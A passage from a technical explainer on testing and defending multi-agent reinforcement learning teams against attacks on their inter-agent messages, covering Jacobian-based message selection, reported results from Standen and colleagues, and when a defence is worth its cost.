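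where $d(a)$ is the value of the best action minus the value of action $a$. They call these the untargeted, maximum and weighted losses. The formula for $L_m$ here follows their description, because the printed one uses the largest $d$ where the value of the worst action belongs.

Suppose a predator values three actions at 10, 9.5 and 2. The untargeted loss only pushes the predator away from the best action, so the attack may lead it to take the second, which is worth 0.5 less to the team. The maximum loss pushes it towards the third action, which is worth 8 less than the best but is harder to bring about. The weighted loss is a compromise that puts 94% of its weight on the third action and 6% on the second.

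The Jacobian is the list of slopes of $L$ with respect to every entry of every incoming message. To score the message that agent $j$ sends to agent $i$, the tester adds up the absolute slopes of its entries:

$$P_{ij} = \sum_k \left|\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial m_{ij,k}}\right|.$$

A small change to a high-scoring message can shift the receiving agent's decision a lot. The attacker uses these scores to pick the highest-scoring messages each agent receives, choose the agent with the largest total score as its victim, and attack only at steps where that total exceeds a threshold.

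In an invented example with three predators, the attacker may alter one message per step. Predator A's two messages have slopes of (0.2, −0.1) and (−1.5, 0.5), which give scores of 0.3 and 2.0. The highest scores for the other two predators are 0.9 and 0.4. The attacker therefore chooses A's second message and, if the threshold is 1.5, attacks at this step. It moves the message along the slope in 20 increments of 0.1, staying within a distance of 1 from the original.

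The score is based on a slope, so it describes only what happens close to the true message. Replacing a message outright can do great harm even if its score is low. Testers who are concerned about replacement should also swap in other valid messages, one sender at a time.

### What the harder test found

Standen and colleagues attacked two kinds of team in five tasks, at about a quarter, half and three quarters of the steps, for a total of thirty scenarios. One kind of team shares its raw observations. The other uses RIAL, whose agents pick each message from a small fixed set, and was harder to disturb in most tasks. For comparison, the researchers ran six earlier rules for timing an attack, such as attacking when the gap between the victim's best and worst action is large. With these rules, the attacker chose messages at random and used the untargeted loss.

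The table gives the reward when the attacker struck at about three quarters of the steps. The column for earlier rules shows the reward under whichever of the six did the most damage.

| Team and task | No attack | Earlier rules | Jacobian, maximum loss | Jacobian, weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared observations, navigation | 1.56 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.70 |
| Shared observations, predators | 42.4 | 32.7 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
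| Shared observations, predators with diagonal moves | 35.6 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 17.1 |
| Shared observations, small junction | −1.33 | −16.6 | −18.3 | −18.1 |
| Shared observations, large junction | −28.2 | −261.1 | −177.6 | −190.4 |
| RIAL, navigation | 0.68 | −0.01 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| RIAL, predators | 38.8 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 39.7 |
| RIAL, predators with diagonal moves | 35.5 | About 35 | 29.7 | 32.9 |
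| RIAL, small junction | −1.85 | −2.10 | −2.08 | −2.08 |
| RIAL, large junction | −25.8 | −32.8 | −26.1 | −27.1 |

The clearest success against RIAL came in the predator game with diagonal moves. The maximum loss lowered the reward from 35.5 to 29.7, while the earlier rules had almost no effect, so a tester who used only those rules would have judged this team safe. The victim changed its action at 54% of attacked steps under the maximum loss, compared with at most 33% under the earlier rules.

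The attack had this effect only when it combined the maximum loss with choosing messages by score. The reward fell only to 33.7 when Standen and colleagues kept the maximum loss but chose messages at random, and only to 34.4 when they chose messages by score but used the untargeted loss.

The predators still caught about four of the six prey, as many as before. The reward is 10 for each catch, minus 0.5 for each agent that tries and fails, so the fall of 5.8 corresponds to about twelve more failed attempts per episode. Standen and colleagues say that the attacks on RIAL reduce the reward by delaying success, but the reward in this game doesn't depend on time.

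RIAL also did badly in navigation, where the new attack cut its reward from 0.68 to 0.11 and an earlier rule cut it to −0.01. It held up better in the other three tasks. At the large junction, the new attack had little effect and an earlier rule did more damage. The full paper claims improved impact "particularly" against more robust communication methods, whereas the conference version by Standen and colleagues describes the attack as generally more effective against shared observations. The table supports the second description. The conference version also reports an average improvement of 42% over the earlier rules, but only across the half of the scenarios where the new attack did best. This excludes cases such as the large junction with shared observations, where the new attack did far less harm than an earlier rule.

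Choosing messages by score did about as well as choosing them at random, or better, in 29 of the 30 scenarios, so it is a safe default. The choice of loss can matter far more. At the large junction with shared observations, with about half the steps attacked, the reward was −31.7 under the untargeted loss and −218.4 under the maximum loss.

The formulas show how timing could cause this difference. For a car with only two actions, the slope of the untargeted loss is proportional to the probability of the worse action, and the slope of the maximum loss is proportional to the probability of the better action. If the car should stop and gives stopping a probability of 0.99, these factors are 0.01 and 0.99. The untargeted loss therefore gives high scores when the car is undecided, which is often when the choice matters least, while the maximum loss gives high scores when the car is sure, perhaps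 because going would cause a crash.

A tester should run the Jacobian attack and the earlier timing rules, then report the lowest return any of them produced and the share of steps actually attacked. Standen and colleagues set their thresholds from episodes without an attack, and found that attacks changed the team's behaviour enough to make the attack rate hard to control.

All these teams were undefended. To use the attack on a defended team, the tester has to calculate the slopes through the defence as well, or the attack will be designed for the undefended team. This is easy for a network that weights messages but fails for a vote, because a small change to one message usually leaves the winning action the same and the slope is zero. A larger change might still reverse the vote, so a zero slope doesn't make it secure. Yu and colleagues had a similar problem with AME, to which they could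 not apply an attack objective that maximises the change in the probabilities of all actions. For such defences, the tester can calculate slopes for the policy that casts the votes, or use an attacker trained by trial and error.

### When a defence is worth its cost

The measurements from these steps can be combined into a decision. The following numbers are illustrative. A team earns 100 with messages and no attack, 80 if it never communicates, and 40 with messages under attack. With a defence, it earns 95 without an attack and 85 under attack. If $q$ is the share of episodes in which an attack occurs, the average returns are

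$$\text{undefended: } 100 - 60q, \qquad \text{silent: } 80, \qquad \text{defended: } 95 - 10q.$$

| Episodes with an attack | Undefended | Silent | Defended |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 80 | 95 |
| 5% | 97 | 80 | 94.5 |
| 10% | 94 | 80 | 94 |
| One third | 80 | 80 | 91.7 |
| Half | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| All | 40 | 80 | 85 |

Without a defence, the team should stop communicating once attacks occur in more than a third of episodes. The defence pays for itself much earlier, at one tenth. In general, a defence breaks even at

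$$q^* = \frac{c}{c + b},$$

where $c$ is what it costs without an attack and $b$ is what it gains under attack. Here $c$ is 5 and $b$ is 45. Only differences between returns enter the formula, so it also works for tasks with negative rewards.

The result depends heavily on which attacker produced the figure of 85. Suppose that attacker had never faced the defence, and retraining it lowers the defended return to 60. The defence then breaks even at 20% instead of 10%. Above about 43%, the team would do better to stay silent, which was never the best option when the defended return was 85. Skipping step 4 could therefore lead a defender to keep open a channel that should be closed.

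Average return is the right measure if the defender can estimate how often attacks will occur, as with faults from broken radios. A deliberate attacker may strike more often once it sees that attacks work. For a defender who expects this, the results under constant attack are the more useful comparison, and there silence is only slightly worse than the defence. If a single failure could injure someone, average return is the wrong measure however often attacks occur.

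### Criteria for a general defence

A particular team may need only a defence that works for one protocol against one attack. Calling a defence general is a stronger claim, and a reasonable standard for that claim has several parts.

- The claim specifies a limit on the attack, such as the number of corrupted messages or the size of each change. For every attack tested within that limit, the defended team earns more than a team trained without messages.
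- The tests include attackers trained against the finished defence, and kinds of attack that its training left out.
- The same design works for continuous and discrete messages and for more than one way of aggregating them. The defender may retrain it for each protocol but doesn't have to redesign it.
- Its cost without an attack is low enough to be worth paying at the attack rate the team expects.
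- Other researchers get similar results when they run it on their own tasks.

The third part matters when a paper claims that a method "works on three protocols". A defender should check whether the researchers retrained the method for each one, because that determines how much work the next protocol will take.

Only a certificate can prove that a defence is general, and only against the attacks it covers and if its assumptions hold for the given team. Without one, researchers who claim that a defence is general should report how many attackers they trained against it, for how long, and what each attacker knew.
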